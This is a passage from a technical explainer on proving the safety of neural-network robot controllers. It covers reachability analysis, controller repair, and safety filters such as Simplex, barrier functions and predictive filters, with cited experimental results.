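Hamilton-Jacobi reachability starts from the collisions and computes which states lead to them. The program first assigns each state *x* a number *l*(*x*), usually the distance to the nearest obstacle, with a negative sign inside the obstacle. It then computes the smallest distance that will occur over the time horizon *T* if the robot does its best and everything outside its control does its worst:

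$$V(x) = \max_{u}\;\min_{d}\;\min_{0 \le t \le T}\; l(x_t)$$

Here *u* stands for the robot's actions, *d* for disturbances such as wind or another vehicle's movements, and *x*ₜ for the state at time *t*. If *V*(*x*) is positive, the robot can avoid a collision from *x*. Otherwise, it cannot guarantee that it will.

For the robot approaching a wall at 95 centimetres per second, the best action is to brake, and stopping takes about 90 centimetres. At 1.2 metres from the wall, *V* is about 30 centimetres. At 70 centimetres, *V* is about −20 centimetres, so the state belongs to the losing set even though the robot has not touched anything.

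Most problems have no such simple solution, so the program divides the state space into a grid and works backwards in time. At each grid point, it compares the present distance with the best value the robot can achieve a moment later and keeps the lower of the two. It repeats this until it has covered the whole horizon.

The grid quickly becomes too large as variables are added. With 100 values per variable, it needs a million points to cover a robot's two coordinates and heading, and 100 million if speed is included. A single pedestrian adds two coordinates and two velocities, which multiplies the number of points by another 100 million. Garg and colleagues computed their optimum for only one obstacle because of this kind of growth.

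Researchers can train a neural network to approximate *V* without a grid. Manganaris and colleagues consider this one of the most promising ways to handle larger systems, but the approximation does not prove safety unless someone also bounds its error.

### When the robot does not know exactly where it is

The usual Hamilton-Jacobi calculation assumes that the robot knows its true state and then picks the best action. A trained controller does neither. It acts on an estimate, and it does whatever its weights determine. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, therefore remove the choice of action from the calculation and treat the estimation error as an opponent. The controller π receives the true state plus an error *e*, which may take the worst value within fixed limits at every moment:

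$$V(x) = \min_{d,\,e}\;\min_{0 \le t \le T}\; l(x_t), \qquad u_t = \pi(x_t + e_t)$$

Lin and colleagues applied this to a simulated rover that drives at 1 metre per second among round obstacles in the dark. The rover estimates its movement from camera images. Its position error can grow by 0.1 metres per second in each coordinate until it switches on its headlights, which resets the error but uses a lot of energy. Its neural network had learned by imitating a conventional controller. They used α,β-CROWN to bound the network's output at 100 million combinations of position, heading and time, which took about 30 minutes. Computing *V* for five seconds of driving then took about 20 seconds.

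The conventional controller was also simulated 10,000 times from each starting state, with random errors. The simulations missed many states from which the calculation found a collision, probably because random errors tend to cancel out, while the worst-case error can push the rover in the same direction throughout. An estimate that drifts steadily to one side would behave more like the worst case.

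Their other example is an aircraft that has to stay on the runway while taxiing. A neural network estimates its position from camera images, and a short formula sets the steering. The formula is simple enough for an exact calculation. This proved the aircraft safe for 20 seconds if the estimation errors stay within limits that contain 99.68% of the errors on a set of simulated test images. The proof failed with limits that contain 99.7% of them.

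The proof does not cover the remaining 0.32% of images, about one in 300. One error outside the limits would not necessarily take the aircraft off the runway, since the calculation assumes the worst error at every moment. But anyone who relies on the guarantee has to know how large the errors can get on real runways, and the test images came from a flight simulator.

### What current tools can handle

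Recent proofs cover small networks and short movements, or systems with very few variables. The table shows some of the larger or longer examples, but not necessarily the largest or longest.

| Study | Task | State variables | Controller | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | rover and one obstacle | 3 | 256 ReLU units | 2.5 seconds |
| Nath and colleagues, 2025 | quadcopter following a planned path past one obstacle | 12 | 16 units | 100 steps, or 5 seconds |
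| Kresse and colleagues, 2026 | car following another car | 2 | 256 lookup tables | unlimited |
| Kresse and colleagues, 2026 | spacecraft docking within a speed limit | 4 | 2,048 lookup tables | until docked, over 850 steps |

The quadcopter proof took about 36 minutes and covers only a small region of starting states around one planned path, with the obstacle's position known. Nath and colleagues put the practical limit of such verification at networks of a few hundred units. When they tried a network with three layers of 256 units, the computed set grew without bound, even though the simulated trajectories stayed bounded.

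Methods that propagate sets cope better with many state variables than methods that use a grid. Shen and Chou report experiments with up to 72 dimensions. At that size, their formulas need a table of 72 by 73 numbers, whereas a grid with 100 values per variable would need 10¹⁴⁴ points.

Different methods can also give very different results. In the rover test with one obstacle, Lin and colleagues used both their grid method and NNV 2.0, a widely used tool that propagates sets, to compute the states from which a collision might occur. NNV's set was 1.9 times as large after half a second and 3.2 times as large after 2.5 seconds. Lin and colleagues developed the grid method themselves, and dividing the sets more finely might have improved NNV's result. Still, one would expect the ratio to grow as over-approximation accumulates.

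Despite these limits, reachability can point to failures that are very rare in simulation. Nath and colleagues ran a million simulations of a quadcopter, using a simplified two-dimensional model, and saw seven collisions. A test of 1,000 runs would have had a 99.3% chance of showing none. The computed reachable set overlapped the obstacle, so the verifier flagged the danger. The overlap alone could have been a false warning, as in the example with the wall, but the seven simulated collisions showed that the danger was real.

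### Why lidar in an unknown building is hard

The Turtlebot's network has 32 hidden units, and the robot's position and heading need only three variables. At that size, a proof for one known room with fixed furniture seems feasible, but the sensor model complicates it.

The controllers in the table all receive the state itself or an estimate of it, whereas the Turtlebot's controller receives seven distances that depend on everything around the robot. In a known room, a program can compute these distances by geometry, but near an edge a small movement can change a reading abruptly. If a beam hits a chair leg at 0.3 metres from some positions in a box and misses it from others, the verifier has to consider every reading from 0.3 metres to a full metre. That includes 0.6 metres, a reading that may never occur but for which the network might drive the robot forward.

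In their survey, Manganaris and colleagues describe an early proof of this kind, in which Sun and colleagues (2019) verified a simulated quadrotor that steered by lidar. Sun and colleagues assumed linear motion and replaced the continuous system with a finite number of abstract states. Manganaris and colleagues consider this way of modeling the environment unrealistic in most cases, and the number of abstract states can grow very rapidly.

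In an unknown building, the engineer must also specify which surroundings are possible. A proof for a single floor plan may no longer hold once someone moves a chair. If the proof instead allows any sensor readings at every step, an obstacle could appear directly in front of the robot at any moment, and no controller that ever drives forward would pass.

A useful proof needs an assumption in between, such as "up to ten round obstacles that do not move". Describing ten such obstacles takes 30 numbers, because each one needs two coordinates and a radius. The verifier also has to track the obstacles from step to step, because a chair stays where it is when the robot moves.

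The specification also has to include a minimum obstacle size, because a thin obstacle can fit between the lidar's beams. Even at 18.5 centimetres from the lidar, the gaps between beams are almost 10 centimetres wide. Assuming that every obstacle is at least 10 centimetres wide would make the proof easier, but it would exclude much of the furniture in a real office, since most chair legs are thinner than that.

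### Repairing a controller that fails

When a proof fails, engineers usually retrain the network and try again, but retraining can introduce new faults elsewhere. Kresse and colleagues instead use the failed proof to find out which decisions to change. Their method, ReachECO, works on controllers that divide the state space into many small cells and choose one action for each. The verifier can read the action for a cell directly and needs no bounds on the network's output. The repair has four stages:

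1. Forward reachability runs until a box of possible states leads to a collision.
2. The program looks for a different action in that box that avoids the collision. If there is none, it goes back one step and looks for an action there that keeps the robot safe for two steps, and so on.
3. It combines the changes from all such failures. Each cell can have only one action, so if two repairs require different actions in the same cell, the program has to find another solution for one of them.
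4. It runs the verification again from the earliest step that the changes affect.

The program stops when the controller passes or when it can find no repair. It also records the states from which no action helped. This speeds up later searches, because the program can reject any action that leads to one of these states without looking further ahead.

Kresse and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that follows another car travelling at a constant speed. They trained five controllers with PPO for 200,000 steps each. At every step a controller earned up to 10 points for driving smoothly, and a collision deducted 2,000. Falling more than 200 metres behind deducted 800 and ended the episode. They then ran each controller 1,000 times before and after the repair:

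| Controller | Runs with a collision, before | After | Average reward, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.6% | 0% | 2,440 | 3,943 |
| 2 | 33.4% | 0% | 1,957 | 3,916 |
| 3 | 12.2% | 0% | 3,183 | 3,895 |
| 4 | 29.8% | 0% | 2,091 | 3,798 |
| 5 | 22.1% | 0% | 2,499 | 3,754 |

All five controllers were unsafe before the repair. Afterwards, none of them collided. The verifier proved all five safe for an unlimited time when starting from about 96% of the relevant states in which braking can still prevent a collision.

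Too small a penalty is unlikely to explain the original crashes. With the training discount factor of 0.99, driving perfectly smoothly forever is worth only 1,000 points, half the penalty for an immediate collision. The repaired controllers also scored higher under the same reward, so the original crashes were learning errors. Longer training might have removed some of them, but none of the five runs produced a collision-free controller when the researchers fine-tuned a conventional network on the same task for another 200,000 steps with a distance-based reward.

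The repairs were fairly small. When the program was given the losing set, it took about two seconds per controller and changed the action in about 8% of states. When it was given only the definition of a collision, it took 19 seconds and changed about 13%. In the second case the researchers had to restrict the search to full braking, because some repairs required searching 11 or more steps ahead. With the 11 actions they had used on a smaller version of the problem, there are about 285 billion possible 11-step sequences.

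In another test, a simulated car had to steer around two obstacles. The original controller completed 1,000 runs without a failure, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. The program repaired the controller in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells, and the repaired controller passed verification. The simulated car almost never entered some of those cells. Kresse and colleagues cannot tell whether the repair removed a rare failure or only a false warning.

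The car-following proof depends on a very favourable model, in which the controller receives the exact distance and relative speed and can brake at 100 metres per second squared, about ten times the acceleration of gravity. If the cars are closing at 30 metres per second, it needs only 4.5 metres to avoid a collision. With more realistic braking of 8 metres per second squared, it would need about 56 metres, and the proof would not apply. The proof also does not cover a car in front that brakes.

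## Safeguards that override the controller

Engineers cannot yet produce closed-loop proofs for a network that steers by lidar through an unknown building. They can instead leave the network unverified and put a smaller component, called a safety filter, between it and the wheels. The filter receives every command and changes or blocks those it classifies as unsafe. If the filter is simple enough to prove correct, the proof holds whatever the network outputs.

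Krasowski calls this online verification. Offline verification has to cover every state the robot could enter and be repeated whenever someone retrains the network. An online check covers only the current state and the actions available in it, so retraining the network doesn't require a new proof.

For the Turtlebot, a filter can be a single rule that ignores the score for FORWARD and takes the higher-scoring turn whenever the beam straight ahead reads less than 18.5 centimetres. This rule would make all 780 controllers satisfy the property for an obstacle straight ahead, which most of them violated, without anyone having to examine their weights. It also covers the flat wall at 15 centimetres that the original query left out. However, it misses a table leg that falls between two beams, and a blocked robot may turn left and right in front of the obstacle forever.

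### How much room a robot needs to stop

The simulated Turtlebot can stop at once, but a faster robot needs room to brake, so its filter has to act earlier. Suppose a robot drives at 1 metre per second, brakes at 1 metre per second squared, and takes 0.2 seconds from detecting an obstacle to applying the brakes. With speed *v*, delay τ and braking *a*, its stopping distance is

$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 \text{ metres}.$$

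If the obstacle is moving towards the robot, the filter also has to allow for the distance the obstacle covers in the 1.2 seconds before the robot stops.

| Situation | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle | 0.7 m |
| Delay of 0.5 seconds instead of 0.2 | 1.0 m |
| Slippery floor that halves the braking | 1.2 m |
| Person approaching at 1 metre per second | 1.9 m |
| Robot driving at 2 metres per second | 2.4 m |
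| Person approaching at 2 metres per second | 3.1 m |

The designer has to choose these numbers in advance and for the worst case. They also limit the robot's speed. With a lidar range of one metre and people approaching at 1 metre per second, this robot could drive at no more than about 0.54 metres per second.

### Switching to a simple controller

The oldest of the three designs described here is the Simplex architecture, which engineers developed for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems. It combines an untrusted controller, a simple safe controller and a monitor that chooses between them:

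1. The untrusted controller, here the neural network, computes a command.
2. The monitor checks whether the safe controller could still recover from the current state.
3. If it could, the network's command goes to the motors. Otherwise the safe controller takes over.
4. The monitor returns control to the network once the state is well inside the safe region.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, first tried this on a pendulum that a small network balanced upright. They estimated the region from which a standard linear controller can bring the pendulum back. The monitor uses an index that is 0 at the balance point and 1 at the edge of that region. The linear controller takes over at 1 and keeps control until the index has fallen to 0.1, because with a single threshold the two controllers could alternate rapidly.

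A monitor that checks only the current state can switch too late, because one bad command could carry the pendulum from just inside the region to a point beyond recovery. It should therefore check the predicted next state. Nesti and colleagues pointed this out but omitted the prediction because they had little computing time to spare, their estimate of the region was cautious, and the problem never came up in their experiments.

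### Three speed zones around a lidar controller

Nesti and colleagues' second test used a rover that drove down a corridor about two metres wide. Its network received three lidar distances, one straight ahead and one at 45° to each side, and output a forward speed and a turning speed. The reward at each training step was the distance gained towards the goal minus 1, plus 300 for arriving or minus 100 for a collision. Without discounting, an immediate crash scores about −100 and standing still for all 1,000 steps scores −1,000, so here too crashing scores higher than standing still. They did not try to optimise the reward, because they were studying the architecture around the network.

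The monitor divided the space around the rover into three zones. When all three were clear, it passed the network's commands through unchanged. An obstacle in the first zone limited the speed to 1.5 metres per second, and one in the second to 1 metre per second. An obstacle in the third, closest zone stopped the rover, and a human operator had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again.

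To test the zones, the researchers drove the rover at a wall at nearly its top speed of 3 metres per second, and it stopped in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond lidar cycle. They also simulated an attacker who doubled the network's speed commands. The rover weaved along the corridor and the zones slowed it, mostly in the bends, but it reached the end without stopping.

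These tests support the design but do not verify it. The team set the zone distances by experiment because the wheels slipped on the corridor floor. They report individual runs, not a collision rate. The network's own output never exceeded 1 metre per second, so the speed limits had no effect in ordinary driving and only the stop mattered.

The monitor and the network ran on the same board but in separate virtual machines, and only the network's machine had internet access. A fault or an attack on the network's side should therefore leave the monitor running.

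### Correcting the command with a barrier function

Simplex replaces the network's whole command. A filter based on a control barrier function changes the command as little as possible. The designer chooses a function *h* that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, the reverse of the sign used for barrier functions in closed-loop proofs. For the braking robot at distance *d* from a wall, a suitable choice is

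$$h = d - 0.2 - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

which is the room left over if the robot brakes now. The 0.2 metres allow for the delay at top speed. The filter then accepts only commands *u* that satisfy the barrier condition

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\,h(x)$$

where *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes and α is a positive constant. The spare room may shrink quickly while there is plenty of it, but only slowly when there is little. At zero it may not shrink at all, so *h* never becomes negative. Among the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the network's.

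Suppose the robot is 1 metre from the wall and driving at 1 metre per second, so *h* is 0.3. If the command *u* is an acceleration, *h* changes at a rate of −1 − *u*. With α set to 1, the condition becomes

$$-1 - u \ge -0.3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad u \le -0.7.$$

If the network commands a constant speed, the filter makes the robot brake at 0.7 metres per second squared. If the network already commands braking at 0.8, the filter changes nothing. At 1.7 metres from the wall, the filter lets the robot hold its speed but not accelerate.

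Full braking keeps *h* constant in this example, so the filter always has an acceptable command, but a badly chosen function can leave it with none. Suppose the designer leaves braking distance out of the function, using *h* = *d* − 0.2 with α = 4. The condition lets the robot drive at 1 metre per second until it is 0.45 metres from the wall. It needs 0.5 metres to stop even without a delay, so it hits the wall. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of barrier functions, which do not by themselves ensure that the motors and brakes can carry out the required command. Constructing a good function also takes a motion model or recorded data. Once the function exists, the filter can run much faster than one that plans ahead.

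### Keeping a stopping plan in reserve

A predictive safety filter does plan ahead. Before it lets a command through, it looks for a complete plan that begins with that command and ends safely. If there is none, it looks for the plan whose first command differs least from the network's:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_0 - u_{\text{network}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i),\;\; x_i \text{ safe},\;\; x_N \in X_f$$

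Here *x*₀ is the current state, *f* is the motion model and *N* is the number of steps in the plan. *X*_f is a set of states in which the robot can stay safe indefinitely, for example, stopped and clear of all obstacles. The filter carries out only the first command and then plans again.

Suppose the braking robot makes a decision every 0.2 seconds. At 1 metre from the wall, the network commands full speed. The robot will be 0.8 metres away at the next decision and can still stop within 0.7 metres, so the filter allows the command. At 0.8 metres, the same command would leave only 0.6 metres, so the filter blocks it. The filter always has an alternative, because the stopping plan from the previous decision is still valid.

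Vaaler, Husa and colleagues built such a filter in *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation* (2023), for a simulated model ship that a PPO network steered along a path. The filter planned 25 seconds ahead and took less than 10 milliseconds on average. It penalised changes to the thrust more heavily than changes to the steering, so the ship tended to go round obstacles instead of slowing down.

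Tests compared networks with and without the filter in 100 random scenarios each with fixed obstacles, with fixed and moving obstacles, and with currents and other disturbances added. The ship never collided with the filter on, but without it collided in 2, 4 and 5 scenarios respectively. A hundred scenarios without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of almost 3%. The comparison is also uneven, because the filter was given the positions and velocities of the other ships and the unfiltered network was not. When the filter had only lidar data, some collisions with moving obstacles still occurred during training.

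The next tests used maps of a Norwegian fjord and recorded ship traffic. On one route across the fjord, the filter cut the collision rate from 17% to zero. Over all three routes, the ship with the filter still collided in 3 of 300 runs. In one of these, another ship was crossing ahead at a safe distance and then turned towards the ship with the filter. The filter had assumed that the other ship would keep its course and speed. The tests were harsh in one respect, since the recorded ships made no attempt to avoid other ships.

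### What the guarantee rests on

The braking robot is safe only if its filter detects every obstacle in time, uses accurate estimates of how well the robot brakes and how fast obstacles can move, and has a safe action to fall back on. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

A filter that uses the same lidar as the network has the same blind spots. Nesti and colleagues gave their monitor only lidar data and used the camera only for the network, partly because lidar measures distance directly and certified lidar products exist. They also discarded every lidar point more than half a metre above the ground, roughly the height of the rover.

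Motion models are never exact, so a robust filter allows for errors up to a stated size. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues flew a real drone in 2024, the largest error they measured was 0.1267. Because there were many outliers, they set the limit at 0.0515, the mean plus three standard deviations. The guarantee does not cover larger errors. Vaaler and colleagues proved that their final safe set works for a simplified linear model of the ship, and they note that the full model needs a further check.

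Krasowski points out that the movements of people and other vehicles are harder to model than the robot's own, because nobody knows what they will do next. If the safety proof assumes a low maximum speed for obstacles, it does not cover accidents with faster ones, but assuming a high maximum makes the robot keep a much larger distance.

A Turtlebot among furniture is always safe standing still, but a ship that stops in front of another ship may still be hit. Sometimes no safe plan exists, and the filter must still choose an action. Both the ship's filter and the drone's used soft limits, which let the program break a limit at a high penalty when it cannot find a plan that respects all of them. This keeps the filter running, but the strict guarantee does not hold when no such plan is found.

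### Training behind a filter

A filter can also protect the robot while it learns. In Vaaler and colleagues' simplest scenario, the ship crashed in about 40% of episodes early in training without the filter, but never crashed with it. However, if the filter prevents every collision, the collision penalty never applies and the network learns nothing from it. The network can then steer straight at an obstacle without being penalized, because the filter turns the ship away.

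Designers therefore penalise something that still happens. One option is to penalise each correction in proportion to its size:

$$r' = r - \lambda\,\|u_{\text{network}} - u_{\text{applied}}\|^2$$

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used this version. Vaaler and colleagues used the absolute size of the correction instead of its square. They also tried a penalty for predicted risk, which grows as lidar distances shrink and as obstacles approach. They trained networks with different combinations of the two penalties and tested each network in 100 scenarios with fixed obstacles.

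| Penalties during training | Test episodes without a collision |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23% |
| Corrections | 94% |
| Predicted risk | 99% |
| Both | 99% |

The filter was on throughout training and off in these tests, so the rise from 23% to 94% measures how much more avoidance the network itself had learned, not how well the filter protects a ship. Without either penalty, the network had little reason to learn avoidance. The gap between 94% and 99% is only five episodes and could be partly chance.

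Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues combined three changes to training. The filter corrected every action, the reward penalised the corrections, and episodes began only in states from which the filter could find a safe plan. The researchers compared this combination with ordinary training on the simulated figure of eight described earlier. The first row of the table gives the results for ordinary training with the penalty that worked best.

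| Training | Training steps outside the limits | Return with the filter | Return without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 67.0% | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 0.23% | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 0.22% | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 0.22% | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 0.22% | 202.4 | 202.3 |

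Filtering almost eliminated violations during training, and the soft limits account for the rest. The returns with the filter are too close together to show a clear winner, since they vary by about 14 points within each row. The last column shows that with a light correction penalty, the network flew well with the filter and very badly without it. With heavier penalties, it flew about equally well either way. But every network broke the limits without the filter, so a good return without it does not justify removing it.

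A network that has never trained with a filter may keep repeating a forbidden command. The filter blocks it each time, which makes the robot's motion jerky. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that training with the filter made changes in the motor commands up to 75% less abrupt than ordinary training without penalties did.

The predictive filter made each simulated step take about five times as long, but the drone needed 2.5 times fewer steps to reach a return of 200 than with unpenalised training, partly because it spent no time in hopeless states. Needing fewer steps matters most when training happens on a physical robot.

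### Filtering the training updates

All these filters must run while the robot drives. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply a similar correction during training. Their method, RSGF-RL, changes any update to the network's weights that would take the policy over a safety limit. The finished policy then runs without a filter.

Let *V*(θ) be the expected safety cost of a policy with weights θ, minus the permitted cost, so the policy respects the limit when *V* is zero or less. PPO proposes a change to the weights. RSGF-RL takes the nearest change ξ that satisfies

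$$\alpha V(\theta) + \nabla V(\theta)^{\top}\xi + \frac{\beta}{2}\|\xi\|^2 \le 0.$$

The first two terms are the barrier condition again, with *h* = −*V* and the weights in place of the robot's state. The third term discourages large changes to the weights, because the estimated slope ∇*V* would be unreliable for them.

If the starting policy respects the limit, Mestres and colleagues prove that

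$$P\big(V(\theta_t) \le c \;\text{ for all } t = 0,\dots,K\big) \ge 1 - K\eta$$

over *K* updates. The allowance *c* covers errors in estimating the cost and its slope. The sampling part shrinks with more simulated episodes, but any systematic bias remains. The designer chooses η, the permitted chance of failure per update. For 95% confidence over 1,000 updates, η has to be 0.00005. If the starting policy breaks the limit, the excess shrinks towards *c* as training continues.

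The proof assumes that the slope of *V* changes at a bounded rate, that the updates are small enough, and that the condition above has a solution every time. The estimates and their bias must also stay within fixed bounds. Each update needs a minimum number of independent episodes. This minimum grows slightly faster than the number of weights in the network, and the drone's network has more than 130,000 weights.

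A second result connects the limit on expected cost to the chance of a collision. Without discounting, a suitable cost ensures that the robot stays in the safe set for a whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. Discounting weakens this guarantee because violations late in the episode count for less. The drone makes 1,000 decisions in a ten-second episode, with δ set to 0.05. At the experiments' discount factor of 0.99, the formula bounds its probability of leaving the safe set at about 115. The bound for the humanoid is about 3. Both bounds exceed 1, so the result guarantees nothing over a full episode at these settings. A stricter cost limit would restore the guarantee but make the policy more cautious.

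Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments did not meet the theory's requirements on the number of episodes and the size of the updates, and that they have no tight bounds on the bias. Even if all the assumptions held, the guarantee would apply only to the simulated situations used to train the policy.

The evidence for the trained policies therefore comes from the experiments. The humanoid, a Unitree G1, had to respect posture limits while walking, squatting and crawling. In the squatting task, penalty-trained PPO did about as well as RSGF-RL on both safety and performance, but only with a well-chosen penalty, which the researchers could not identify in advance.

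The drone had to reach changing targets among obstacles, some of which flew towards it. PPO's reward penalized entering a safety margin, being within half a second of entering it, and colliding. Even so, PPO increased its return at the expense of more violations, while RSGF-RL kept violations low and achieved a comparable return. Heavier penalties made PPO unstable, as in the earlier drone experiments. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that more careful tuning might have helped PPO. The physical drone avoided the obstacles in the demonstrations, but these do not provide a collision rate.

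### Blocked robots and lost performance

A filter that stops a robot too often makes the robot useless. Nesti and colleagues kept the side zones of their rover small because larger ones would have triggered many needless stops in the narrow corridor. Small zones were workable because the network drove the rover slowly. A faster robot in the same corridor would have had either more needless stops or a smaller safety margin.

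The ship had similar trouble. Among hundreds of small islands, it sometimes avoided every obstacle but never reached its goal, because every way forward would have violated the minimum distance. It would have had to turn back, which it had rarely needed to do in training. On another route, it failed to pass in front of a crossing ship and travelled alongside it for several hundred metres. A filter that computes only the smallest immediate correction does not search for a better route. The global planner could supply one if someone has programmed it to detect that the robot is stuck.

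Filtering can also reduce performance without blocking the robot. For the drone trained with neither a filter nor a penalty, switching the filter on lowered the return from 222.1 to 200.2. Part of that loss was unavoidable, because the drone could follow the whole path only by exceeding the position limits, which the filter prevented.

Krasowski describes the same trade-off for a vehicle that must cross another's path. With a strict guarantee, the first vehicle slows down to let the other pass and arrives later. If the model allows the other vehicle to do almost anything, standing still at the junction may be the only action the filter can prove safe.

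### Stops ordered by a supervisor

A person can also stop the robot from outside. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) repeals the European Union's Machinery Directive of 2006. Section 3.2.4 of its Annex III requires autonomous mobile machinery to have a supervisory function, according to a white paper from HMS Networks, a supplier of industrial communication equipment. This function lets a supervisor receive information about the machine remotely and bring it to a safe stop.

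Human supervision is useful when a robot is stuck or behaving strangely, but it is too slow to replace an automatic filter. If the supervisor takes two seconds to react, a robot driving at 1 metre per second travels two metres before it begins to brake.
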